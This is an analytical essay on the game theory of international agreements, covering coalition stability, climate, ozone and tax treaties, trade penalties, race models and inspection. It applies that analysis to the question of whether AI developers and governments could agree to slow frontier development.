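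In an example with ten parties, each party that holds back gives up 7.5 and provides a benefit of 3 to each of the ten, itself included. A party that holds back alone has a net loss of 4.5. If all ten hold back, each has a net gain of 30 − 7.5 = 22.5. If only two hold back, each of them loses 1.5, but if three do, each of them gains 1.5. So k, the smallest number of parties that gain by holding back together, is 3.

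| Parties holding back | Each of them gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 9 | 19.5 | 27 |
| 10 | 22.5 | – |

A party that stops holding back saves 7.5 and loses 3, whatever the others do, so no party would hold back if each weighed only its own gains and losses. Barrett's 1994 paper instead assumes that members of an agreement choose what is best for the members as a group, and that they reconsider when someone joins or leaves.

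In a three-member agreement, each member gives up 7.5 by holding back, but its restraint brings the members 9 in total, so all three hold back. If one leaves, each remaining member's restraint brings the pair only 6, so both stop. The party that left would then get 0 instead of 1.5, so no member has a reason to leave. An outsider has no reason to join either, because its payoff would fall from 9 to 4.5. For the same reason, a four-member agreement would not last, because any member could gain by leaving while the other three continued to hold back. Three is therefore the only stable size above zero.

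If each party's restraint gives everyone 1 instead of 3, and the party still gives up the same amount, a group needs at least eight members to gain from restraint. An agreement of eight is stable for the same reason as before.

| | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable number of members | 3 | 8 |
| Each member gets | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Each outsider gets | 9 | 8 |
| Each gets if all ten hold back | 22.5 | 2.5 |
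| Total gain, out of the total possible | 67.5 of 225 | 20 of 25 |

The agreement with eight members achieves less than a third of the total gain of the agreement with three, even though its wider membership makes it look more successful. Barrett similarly concluded that when many countries are involved, an environmental treaty attracts wide membership only if full cooperation would achieve little more than the countries would achieve separately.

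In Barrett's model, countries choose how much to cut pollution, and treaty members cut more as their number grows. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, published a worked version with ten countries. Their combined payoff is 38,000 without a treaty and 200,000 with full cooperation. The stable treaty has three members and raises the total to 57,200, about 12 percent of the possible improvement. With this type of cost and benefit, the stable number is three for any group of three or more countries. Other formulas give anything from no members to all of them, so the number matters less than the reason for it, which is that one departure from a large agreement changes the remaining members' calculations only slightly and gives them no reason to respond harshly.

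### Would members really behave this way?

In the model, all parties are identical, members keep their promises, and each party decides whether to join or leave assuming that the others won't change their membership. The model also leaves out payments to members and penalties on outsiders, such as trade restrictions.

Identical parties have no way of deciding who should join an agreement, since each would rather stay out. The FAO's account suggests that differences between parties help, because those with the most to gain are the obvious ones to join. But differences can also make several agreements possible, and the parties then have to settle on one.

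Barrett argues that full cooperation may be impossible to sustain among three or more players, even if they meet repeatedly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, patient players can sustain full cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating with anyone who defects, but Barrett says the theorems behind this result assume the players cannot renegotiate. If one of ten parties defects, the other nine can punish it by racing too, but each of them would give up 19.5 per round. They would be better off forgiving the defector or carrying on without it, and the defector knows this. Fudenberg and Koh's finding that two companies can hold each other to a safe pace may therefore not carry over to an industry with six.

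Members might also look further ahead than the model allows. Suppose there are six members, each getting 10.5. If one leaves, the other five get 7.5 each. Another will then want to leave, and then another, until only three are left and each outsider gets 9. A member that foresaw this would prefer to stay and keep its 10.5. By the same reasoning, nine members could all stay, because if one left, others would follow until six remained, and the first to leave would end up with 18 instead of 19.5. The tenth party would still stay out, since it gets 27 as the lone outsider and would get 22.5 as a member.

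If members look ahead, the agreement could therefore hold nine members instead of three and achieve 90 percent of the possible gain. But this works only if every member expects the first departure to set off others that nobody will stop. The last three members would be left with 1.5 each, so a member that expected a series of departures would want to be among the first to leave.

### Knowing where the cliff is

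In the ten-party example, every party's restraint adds the same amount of benefit. With some dangers, disaster instead happens only if total restraint falls below a threshold. If every party knows exactly where the threshold is, and the agreement provides just enough restraint to meet it, any member that leaves causes a disaster that it suffers too. Members then no longer gain by free riding, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

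Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how uncertainty affects cooperation in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Players in groups of ten exchanged non-binding pledges, then each decided how much to contribute to averting a loss that would hit the whole group. Some groups knew they needed 150 contributions, while others knew only that the number was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the loss. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, but uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

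When the threshold is known to be 150, a player who expects the others to contribute 135 can prevent disaster by contributing the last 15. When the threshold is uncertain, each unit added to a total between 100 and 200 lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The contributor bears the whole cost of that unit but gets a tenth of the group's benefit, so the players again face a prisoner's dilemma.

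AI looks more like the uncertain version, because nobody knows how capable a system can become before its developer loses control of it, or how much safety research would be enough. Finding out roughly where the danger begins may therefore do more for cooperation than convincing governments that the worst outcome would be terrible. If all sides accepted a test that identified a dangerous level of capability, each would have a clear reason to stop there.

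### Kyoto and Paris

Climate treaties show the problem on a larger scale. The negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol concentrated on emission targets and timetables. Before the treaty came into force, Barrett called this a mistake because they had given little thought to how to get countries to join or comply. He argued that they should have started by asking what kind of agreement they could enforce.

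The Kyoto Protocol came into force in 2005 without the United States. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw, and it left a year later. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but did not accept targets for its second period, which began in 2013. Barrett had pointed out that a country can escape a treaty's obligations by giving notice and leaving. A penalty for breaking the rules is therefore of little use if countries can leave without losing anything. A treaty that can deter countries from leaving can also deter smaller violations, because those require only smaller punishments.

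The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead lets each government set its own target, with no penalty for missing it, and almost every country joined. Barrett had described this type of treaty in 1999. He argued that when countries negotiate by consensus, they might all join, but each would then free ride by promising too little. He thought countries might reasonably prefer such a "broad but shallow" treaty for a problem like climate change, where cutting emissions is cheaper if more countries share the work.

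The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. No other country followed it out in 2020, so the departure of one of the largest members did not set off the further departures that foresighted members would fear. The others may have stayed because the agreement required little beyond what they already intended to do. The American withdrawals also followed changes of president, which suggests that domestic politics influenced them more than any calculation about free riding. Agreements among AI developers could be similarly vulnerable, because a change of government or chief executive can suddenly alter a party's view of the risks.

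Barrett later proposed separate but linked climate agreements, each covering particular gases, instead of a single treaty. An AI agreement could also be divided, with one agreement on tracking advanced chips and another on limiting training. These would need the cooperation of different sets of countries, and a dispute over one would not necessarily end the other.

### More racers, more pressure

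When an agreement fails, the parties are back in a race, and the number of racers affects how dangerous the race is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

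If a team knows nobody's capability, including its own, cutting safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning rather than losing is worth the team's safety level times e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which has a chance of 1/n. These effects balance when the safety level is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. As n grows, each team is less likely to win, so its own cuts are less likely to cause a disaster, and it cuts safety further.

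The model's formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak can try to compensate by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that secrecy undermines pacing, because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no agreement to protect and learn only how strong their rivals are. An inspector who could confirm that a company was obeying a limit, without revealing how close it was to a breakthrough, would address both problems.

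Adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With μ, the importance of capability relative to corner-cutting, at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gets a similar result from a model in which labs divide their computing power between research and other uses. Each lab's research adds to a danger they all share. When another lab joins, each lab accounts for a smaller part of the total danger and has one more rival to win customers from. The table gives results for a scenario that Gan takes largely from the AI Futures Project.

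| Labs | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Months from automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. The calculation also assumes the total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

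The number of labs also affects how rivals respond when one lab slows down a little. In Gan's model, when there are two labs and one slows, the other does too. With three labs, the others slow only if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it, and otherwise they speed up. That threshold rises to eight times with four labs and fifteen times with five. Rivals are therefore most likely to follow a lab that slows down when there are few labs.

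Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms put less of it into safety and more into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all race even though each expects a net loss from building the technology.

Experiments have not yet shown whether adding players has this effect. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a version of Fernández Domingos and Han's race. They ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using two small OpenAI models.

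| Model | Unsafe choices, 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Both models were most reckless with four players, but the differences between group sizes are small compared with the gap between the two models. Pham and colleagues warn against reading the figures as an effect of group size, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, and they had no matching two-player races for comparison. It is also unclear whether such models follow the game. When the researchers quizzed a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

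### How many parties would an AI agreement need?

Schelling compares whalers with people who want a lighthouse. If enough outsiders hunt without limit, whalers who restrain themselves gain nothing, however many of them there are. A lighthouse needs only enough contributors to share its cost, and it doesn't matter how many other ships use it. An agreement to fund AI safety research is like the lighthouse, because a few companies could pay for the research and publish it, and it would be just as useful if nobody else contributed. A pause is more like whaling, because an outsider that keeps going can undo it.

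The further behind an outsider is, the longer it would take to undo a pause. If the leading company stopped, a rival three months behind that kept its pace would catch up in three months. If all the US companies stopped, Amodei's estimate of their lead implies that a Chinese developer would usually catch up within six to twelve months. Catching up would take longer if the leaders slowed down instead of stopping. A twelve-month lead would last 24 months if they worked at half speed and 48 months at three-quarters speed.

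The number of parties that must join an agreement depends on how much restraint it requires. Anthropic could delay pretraining by six weeks without anyone else's consent. A pause of several months would need the other leading US companies, and a pause of more than a year would need China. The slowdown of many years that Lifland wants would eventually need every country able to reach the frontier in that time, including those far from it today.

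These estimates assume that followers keep moving at the same speed when the leaders stop. Followers might slow down, because part of their progress comes from copying the leaders' methods and training on output from the leaders' models. They might also speed up if the leaders' customers, researchers and investors moved to them. Anyone planning a pause would need to know which effect is larger.

For now, the small number of frontier developers is an advantage. Barrett is pessimistic about large groups in which no one party matters much, whereas a handful of companies and two governments could account for most frontier development for a year or two. Governments can further reduce the number of separate promises. If Washington and Beijing each controlled the developers on their own territory, each would have to trust one rival instead of a dozen, and the confidence required in the 15 percent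 example would return to 63 percent. But each government would have to believe that the other could control its own companies, including any that published their weights before the rules took effect.

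## When does joining pay more because others have joined?

In the ten-party example, joining an agreement leaves a party 4.5 worse off, no matter how many others have joined. But if members give one another something that outsiders cannot get, joining becomes more attractive as more parties join.

### A benefit for members only

Suppose each member receives an extra 1 from every other member, perhaps through lower tariffs or shared research. A party still gives up 4.5 by joining, but if five others have joined, it now gets 5 from them.

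| Others already in | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 11.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 15.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 27 | 31.5 | 4.5 |

The prisoner's dilemma has now become a stag hunt, with two equilibria. Nobody wants to be the first to join, but once everybody has joined, nobody wants to leave, because a party that left would get 27 instead of 31.5. Outsiders still benefit from the members' restraint, but once membership reaches the tipping point of five, an outsider would benefit more by joining.

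Joining this kind of agreement takes less trust than joining one that a single defector could ruin. The benefit rises steadily with membership, so a party will join if it expects more than 4.5 of the other nine to join on average. It will expect that if it thinks each of them is slightly more than 50 percent likely to join. In the earlier example, where any one of six rivals could ruin the agreement by defecting, each rival had to be about 93 percent likely to comply.

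The same arithmetic can make a shrinking agreement unravel. If one of ten members leaves, the other nine still have eight partners each and would each lose 3.5 by leaving too. The agreement can survive four departures. After a fifth, the remaining members have only four partners each and would gain 0.5 by leaving. The next departure raises that gain to 1.5, and members keep leaving until none remain. With exactly five members, outsiders would also gain 0.5 by joining, so the outcome depends on who moves first.

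A full agreement can also collapse if the benefit from each partner shrinks or the net cost of membership grows. Each member has nine partners, so at a net cost of 4.5, members do better by leaving if each partner brings a benefit of less than 0.5. If the benefit stays at 1 per partner, they do better by leaving once they agree to so much restraint that the net cost exceeds 9.

### Who has to join first?

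*Tipping Climate Negotiations* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2011) calls a group a "tipping set" if its joining gives all the others a reason to join too. In the ten-party example, any five parties form a tipping set. When the parties differ, a single party may form one.

In one of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, joining is worth 1 for each other member, while staying out is worth 0.91 to party 1, 1.82 to party 2 and so on up to 9.1 for party 10. If party 10 joins, party 1 also joins, because it gets 1 instead of 0.91. Party 2 can then get 2 instead of 1.82, so it joins too, and the others follow in turn. If party 10 later leaves, party 9 has eight partners left, so membership is worth 8 to it. It can get 8.19 outside, so it leaves, and the remaining parties then leave one by one for the same reason.

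The example contains a small error. Party 10 gets 9 in a full agreement and 9.1 outside, so it would leave. Replacing 0.91 with 0.89 fixes this by lowering its outside payoff to 8.9. With this change, party 10 gains only 0.1 by joining and bringing in everyone else, and it would get nothing if the others didn't follow. A country with a dominant AI industry could be in a similar position, because others would wait for it to join but it would have little need for what they offered.

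The first to join can also make joining cheaper for others. When the United States switched to unleaded petrol, it bore the cost of finding a new additive and working out how to adapt engines. Japanese and European carmakers that sold cars there had to build the new engines anyway, so other countries had to pay for little beyond converting their refineries. Methods for testing AI models or verifying a pause could spread the same way, because the first developers to use them would bear most of the cost of inventing them.

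Heal and Kunreuther argue that climate negotiations could tip if joining becomes cheaper as membership grows and staying out eventually costs more than joining. They concede that the European Union cannot tip the negotiations by itself, because it adopted a climate policy and urged others to follow without setting off a cascade.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam. About two dozen countries signed at first and promised to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century.

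*Article 4*, the treaty's trade clause, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Members also had to list products containing CFCs and stop importing those from non-members. A country that stayed out could trade these goods only with other outsiders, so each new member left it with fewer trading partners. The clause lets members exempt a non-member that shows it is keeping to the treaty's limits, so a country can avoid the bans without joining.

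Poorer countries had contributed little to the damage and wanted cheap refrigeration. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members set up a fund to help pay for the switch. The fund started at $160 million over three years, with another $80 million to follow if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. According to Heal and Kunreuther, the treaty had 196 members by August 2010.

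It is hard to tell how much of this success the trade bans explain, because almost every country joined and nobody can observe how many would have stayed out without the bans. Du Pont, the largest CFC producer, had also developed substitutes it could sell at a profit, and *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* mentions the manageable number of sources, financial aid and the members' willingness to revise the rules. AI developers would find restraint harder than the chemical companies did, because they have no safe substitute to sell in place of a more capable model.

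Near-universal membership did not prevent cheating. Countries reported that they had stopped producing CFCs for most uses by 2010, but emissions of CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, then rose by about 30 percent. Only new production in breach of the treaty could explain the increase. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* attributes around 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. China was already a member, so a ban on trade with non-members gave its factories no reason to stop. An agreement meant to deter cheating as well as attract members needs benefits it can withdraw from members that break the rules.

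Emissions of CFC-11 later fell, and Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a lasting fall in emissions of another banned gas (*Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*). But the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, and Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that industrial emissions are delaying the ozone layer's recovery (*Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*). An AI agreement that exempts military systems, or models that companies use only internally, could have a similar gap.

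### The global minimum tax

Countries compete for multinational companies by lowering taxes on profits, and each may fear losing investment if it alone keeps its rate high. In October 2021 more than 130 countries backed a minimum rate of 15 percent for corporate groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. No country has to adopt the tax, but if one taxes a group's profits below the minimum, the rules allow another country to collect the difference.

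Suppose a German group earns €100 million in a country that taxes profits at 5 percent. Leaving aside an allowance for staff and equipment, Germany can charge the group another €10 million to bring the rate on those profits up to 15 percent. The low-tax country could raise its own rate to 15 percent and collect that €10 million instead, without increasing the group's total tax. If the group's home country has no minimum tax, a backstop rule lets other countries where the group operates collect the shortfall. As more countries adopt these minimum-tax rules, groups find it harder to keep their profits taxed below 15 percent, and the remaining low-tax countries have more reason to tax those profits themselves.

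The European Union agreed in December 2022 to bring in the tax from 2024, which added a large bloc of home countries at once. Ireland and Switzerland introduced domestic top-up taxes in 2024, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates did so in 2025. Even Bermuda, which had no general corporate income tax, introduced one at 15 percent.

The United States had helped negotiate the deal, but Congress never adopted it. In January 2025 President Trump declared that it had no force in the United States. Congress then considered extra taxes on investors from countries that applied the backstop rule to American companies. In June the other G7 governments agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies, and Congress dropped the proposal. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026.

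American groups still have to pay any domestic top-up tax in the countries where they operate. But if a low-tax country repeals that tax, other countries can no longer use the minimum-tax rules to collect the difference from an American group. The country could therefore go back to competing for American investment, although the United States applies its own, lower minimum tax to its companies' foreign profits. Low-tax countries still have the original incentive to apply the top-up tax to groups based elsewhere.

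An AI agreement could borrow the idea. If one country let its developers skip expensive safety tests, the countries where they sold their products could charge a levy equal to the saving. The home country would then have little reason to let them skip the tests. The levy would do less to restrain a developer that cared more about reaching superintelligence first than about revenue.

### How large must the penalty be?

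In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) estimated how high a tariff on non-members would have to be to sustain a climate agreement. Club members adopt a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The model divides the world into 15 regions, each of which joins only if it expects to gain. Without a tariff, no region joins, and the agreement collapses even if the simulation starts with the original Kyoto participants as members.

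| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all join | Regions that join at different tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 18% | 9 at 1%; all 15 at 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | About 3 at 2%; 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | About 4 at 9%; never all 15, even at 10% |

The cost of joining rises steeply with the club's target carbon price, but the penalty for staying out does not change. If the target is $25, a large country might choose a price of $2.50 on its own, so joining would mean raising it by $22.50. If the target is $100, the country might choose $10 on its own and would have to raise it by $90. Similarly, a benefit that persuades AI developers to accept outside testing might not persuade them to accept a pause of several years.

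The incentive to join Nordhaus's club is only partly a network effect. At a carbon price of $25 and with no tariff, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4 percent tariff and the other high-income countries already in, it would gain $44.1 billion. Most of that gain comes from $36.7 billion in trade benefits from charging tariffs on the remaining outsiders, and these benefits would disappear if everyone joined. Joining would also save the United States $15.6 billion in losses from other members' tariffs.

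In this model, the United States would gain $23 billion a year from a 2 percent tariff even as the club's first and only member. This result depends on Nordhaus's assumption that outsiders never retaliate, and he proposes changing international trade law to prevent them from doing so. The American response to the minimum tax shows that this assumption can be unsafe. Nordhaus also warns that such tariffs could endanger the open trading system.

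Asking less of some members could make a club easier to build. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) describes a club in which a second tier of countries can avoid tariffs by setting their carbon price at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average. First-tier countries then have a reason to raise their own prices, because doing so raises the second tier's price too. In Iverson's model, a first tier of only the United States and the EU is stable, and the world cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would without coordination.

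### What could members of an AI agreement withhold?

Advanced chips are hard to do without, and only a few countries can supply them. Access to chips would therefore be a strong incentive to join only if those countries took part, however many others did. But more chips also allow a developer to train faster, so members would have to combine access with limits on how developers used the chips.

Access to markets is closer to the ten-party example, because every new member brings more customers. Access would matter most to companies that need sales to pay for their next model. But a government could find it hard to exclude open-weight models, and a state-funded project might not need foreign customers.

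Safety research becomes more useful as more members contribute, but keeping it from outsiders would make their systems more dangerous to everyone. Members of the ozone treaty faced a similar problem. They agreed to discourage exports of technology for making CFCs but remained free to export technology for recycling, destroying or replacing them. Members of an AI agreement could likewise publish methods for making models safer and reserve other benefits for themselves.

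Members could also warn one another about attempts to steal model weights, new forms of misuse and dangerous behaviour in their models. Each new member would see threats that others had missed, though it would also be one more place secrets could leak from. This information may be valuable enough to keep members committed to reporting incidents, but probably not enough to make up for what they would lose in a long pause.

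Finally, a leading company could give members access to its most capable models and cut off any member that broke the rules. Published research and delivered chips are harder to take back. However, a member might use such a model to speed up its own AI research, or train a rival model on the model's output.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries develop civilian nuclear power as part of a bargain in which they promise not to build nuclear weapons. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines whether AI developers could make a similar bargain. In its model, two states gain knowledge through research, which sometimes causes accidents that harm both. At some unknown point, a discovery gives one of them "transformative AI", which brings it a lasting gain and its rival a lasting loss.

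Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The laggard gets tested knowledge without paying for the research, and the leader no longer has to fear being overtaken. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

When ordinary discoveries are so valuable that even a distant laggard would keep researching, the deal may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a laggard one discovery behind tries to overtake the leader instead of accepting the deal. If it is two behind, both sides keep the deal. If it is three or more behind, the leader is not threatened enough to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager find that higher stakes can help the deal hold, because the leader then has more to lose from a race. When they make coming second less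 harmful in this example, the leader refuses to share at any gap.

A leader can sometimes get a laggard to stop racing by sharing knowledge when offering money would fail. A laggard that took money and did no research would fall further behind until it was no longer a threat, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. Access to the leader's models may have the same weakness as money, because a laggard learns much less from using a model than from being taught how to build one.

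But the shared knowledge that deters the leader from cheating would also help the laggard if the deal broke down, leaving the two in a closer race than if the leader had shared nothing. A leader with several laggards would also have to trust all of them with what it shared. Stafford and Trager measure the gap in discoveries, so we can't use their model to judge whether the American lead of six to twelve months over China is the right size for a deal. They find that an exchange can sometimes work even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is researching in secret, for example when accidents are very harmful.

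### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an agreement based on market access. A new international organisation would certify countries according to how well they regulated civilian AI. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. National regulators would inspect their own companies, so leading developers would not have to show their secrets to foreign inspectors.

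To be certified, a country might also have to write the trade restrictions into its own law. Members usually lose something by punishing outsiders, so they are tempted to leave it to others. Under this rule, a member that failed to enforce the restrictions would risk losing its certification. Similar conditions have worked in some areas of shipping regulation.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this stronger version could break down if a key country left. A few large markets would be like party 10 in Heal and Kunreuther's example, and if one left, others might follow. The proposal also doesn't cover AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services, so a certified country could still race through a military programme.

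### Rival clubs and large outsiders

Trager and colleagues also consider a smaller club of friendly countries, which could start sooner and share sensitive information more easily. They warn that countries left out might see its rules as illegitimate. Those countries could also form their own club.

In the ten-party example, suppose a rival club also gives its members 1 for each partner but requires no restraint. A party will choose the club that requires restraint only if it offers at least five more partners than the rival. If the other nine parties have already split between the two clubs, at least seven must be in the one that requires restraint, so the rival raises the tipping point from five to seven. If the United States and China each led a club and their allies would not switch sides, both clubs might fall short of seven.

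A large country may not need what a club offers. If it has its own chips and customers and values each partner at only 0.4, nine partners are worth 3.6 to it, less than the 4.5 it would give up by joining. The other nine parties could still keep their agreement, since each would have eight partners. A minimum tax can raise money without one large country, but a pause in AI development may achieve little if the country outside it can reach the frontier alone.

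Members could offer such a country more, as the ozone treaty's members did for China and India, or accept less restraint from it. But if they exempted the country with the most advanced AI developers, as American companies were exempted from parts of the minimum tax, the agreement would lose much of its value for safety.

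## Can cheating be noticed in time?

A club can't cut off a cheating member until it notices the cheating, and parties that threaten to resume racing if another cheats can't act on that threat until they notice either. Restraint can be worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma if the others would notice cheating quickly, but if they take too long, a party may gain more by cheating than it later loses.

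### How long a lag an agreement can survive

When two parties play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each can hold back as long as the other does, and race permanently once it discovers that the other has cheated. A party that cheats then gains at first but loses later.

Let one period be a quarter of a year, and let the discount factor d be the weight a party gives to a payoff one quarter away. At d = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next quarter counts as 0.9 today, and the same payoff in two quarters counts as 0.81. A party that always holds back gets R every quarter, worth R/(1 − d) in total. A cheat gets T for L quarters, where L is the detection lag, and P in every quarter after that, worth [(1 − d^L)T + d^L P]/(1 − d) in total. Holding back is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ (1 − d^L)T + d^L P, which rearranges to:

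d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the agreement holds only if d^L is at least 0.5. At d = 0.9, the longest lag that meets this condition is six quarters, since d^L is 0.53 after six quarters and 0.48 after seven. At d = 0.7, the limit is one quarter, because d^L falls from 0.7 after one quarter to 0.49 after two.

Real inspectors are more likely to have some chance of catching a cheat each quarter than to be certain of catching one after a fixed time. If that chance is the same every quarter, it must be at least (1 − d)(T − R)/[d(R − P)] to deter cheating.

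| Discount factor per quarter | Longest tolerable lag | Lowest tolerable chance of catching a cheat each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 quarters | 11% |
| 0.8 | 3 quarters | 25% |
| 0.7 | 1 quarter | 43% |

Patient parties can therefore make do with quite poor inspection. The result also depends on neither side knowing when the game will end. If both knew the race would be over in two years, neither would have anything to lose by cheating in the last quarter. Each would expect the other to cheat then, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the quarter before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier quarter.

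In a stag hunt, R is greater than T, so a side gains nothing by cheating, however long the cheating stays hidden. Monitoring is still useful because it gives each side the confidence it needs to hold back. But Fudenberg and Koh found that the temptation to cheat can return if a company can build a lasting lead in secret.

### Why AI may leave little time

The discount factor falls with impatience, but also when the threat of future racing may soon stop mattering. Suppose d would otherwise be 0.9, but there is a 22 percent chance each quarter that someone gains a decisive lead. Then d falls to 0.7, and the tolerable lag shrinks from six quarters to one. The chance of getting that lead first would also raise T, making cooperation even harder to sustain. A chief executive who expects to lose the job, or a company that is running out of money, also has less reason to care about later quarters.

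Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. If so, a cheater gains more from three months of undetected cheating than it would have a year earlier.

A cheat may also keep part of its lead after the others respond. If it then gets 2 each quarter instead of 1, d^L must be at least 0.67, and the tolerable lag at d = 0.9 falls from six quarters to three. The lag includes the time taken to discover the cheating and to respond to it. Governments would have to confirm that an alarm was real and agree on what to do, and companies that had stopped training would need time to restart.

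### When inspection gives away too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why states rarely agree to limit arms, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. In its model, if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting cheating was. With perfect monitoring, each side would see any cheating at once and be no worse off militarily than without a deal, and both would save the cost of arming.

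But inspectors may learn other things that their government can use in a war or an arms race. For a deal to hold, inspection must reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. American intelligence agencies knew how much Iraq had hidden before, so the lack of evidence of active programmes did not reassure them, and the United States invaded in 2003. Their suspicion had some basis, since Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

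The conflict between the two conditions is worse when a capability is small, quick to produce or hard to tell from civilian activity, because inspectors then have to look more closely. It is also worse when other secrets are kept in the same place. Both problems apply to AI. The chips that train a prohibited model can also run a permitted one, and the building that houses them may contain model weights, customers' data and government work. Inspectors who copied the weights would have the capability itself. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a commercial data centre in an open society should be easier to inspect than a military one in a closed state.

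One answer is to let inspectors check only a narrow claim. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example of proving that certain chips are only running models, not training them, without revealing the weights or data. Amodo builds such tools, so it stands to gain if they are adopted. Each side would also have to trust the equipment, which the other might have designed to leak secrets or miss violations.

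Some useful information may not be very secret. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that companies should go back to publishing general technical facts about how they train models, because leading developers in the United States and China probably know most of them already.

### When it is dangerous to know a rival's strength

Even accurate information about a rival can make a race more reckless. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams took the greatest risks when they knew everyone's capability, but the model assumes that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so the state with the better performance is more likely to win but not certain to. A number called decisiveness sets how much more likely.

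In a model of a race between two states, making both states' capabilities public has two opposite effects, compared with each state knowing only its own. If the states learn that they are far apart, they compete less, because the one behind is unlikely to win. If they learn that they are close, they cut safety sharply, because a small gain in speed could decide the race.

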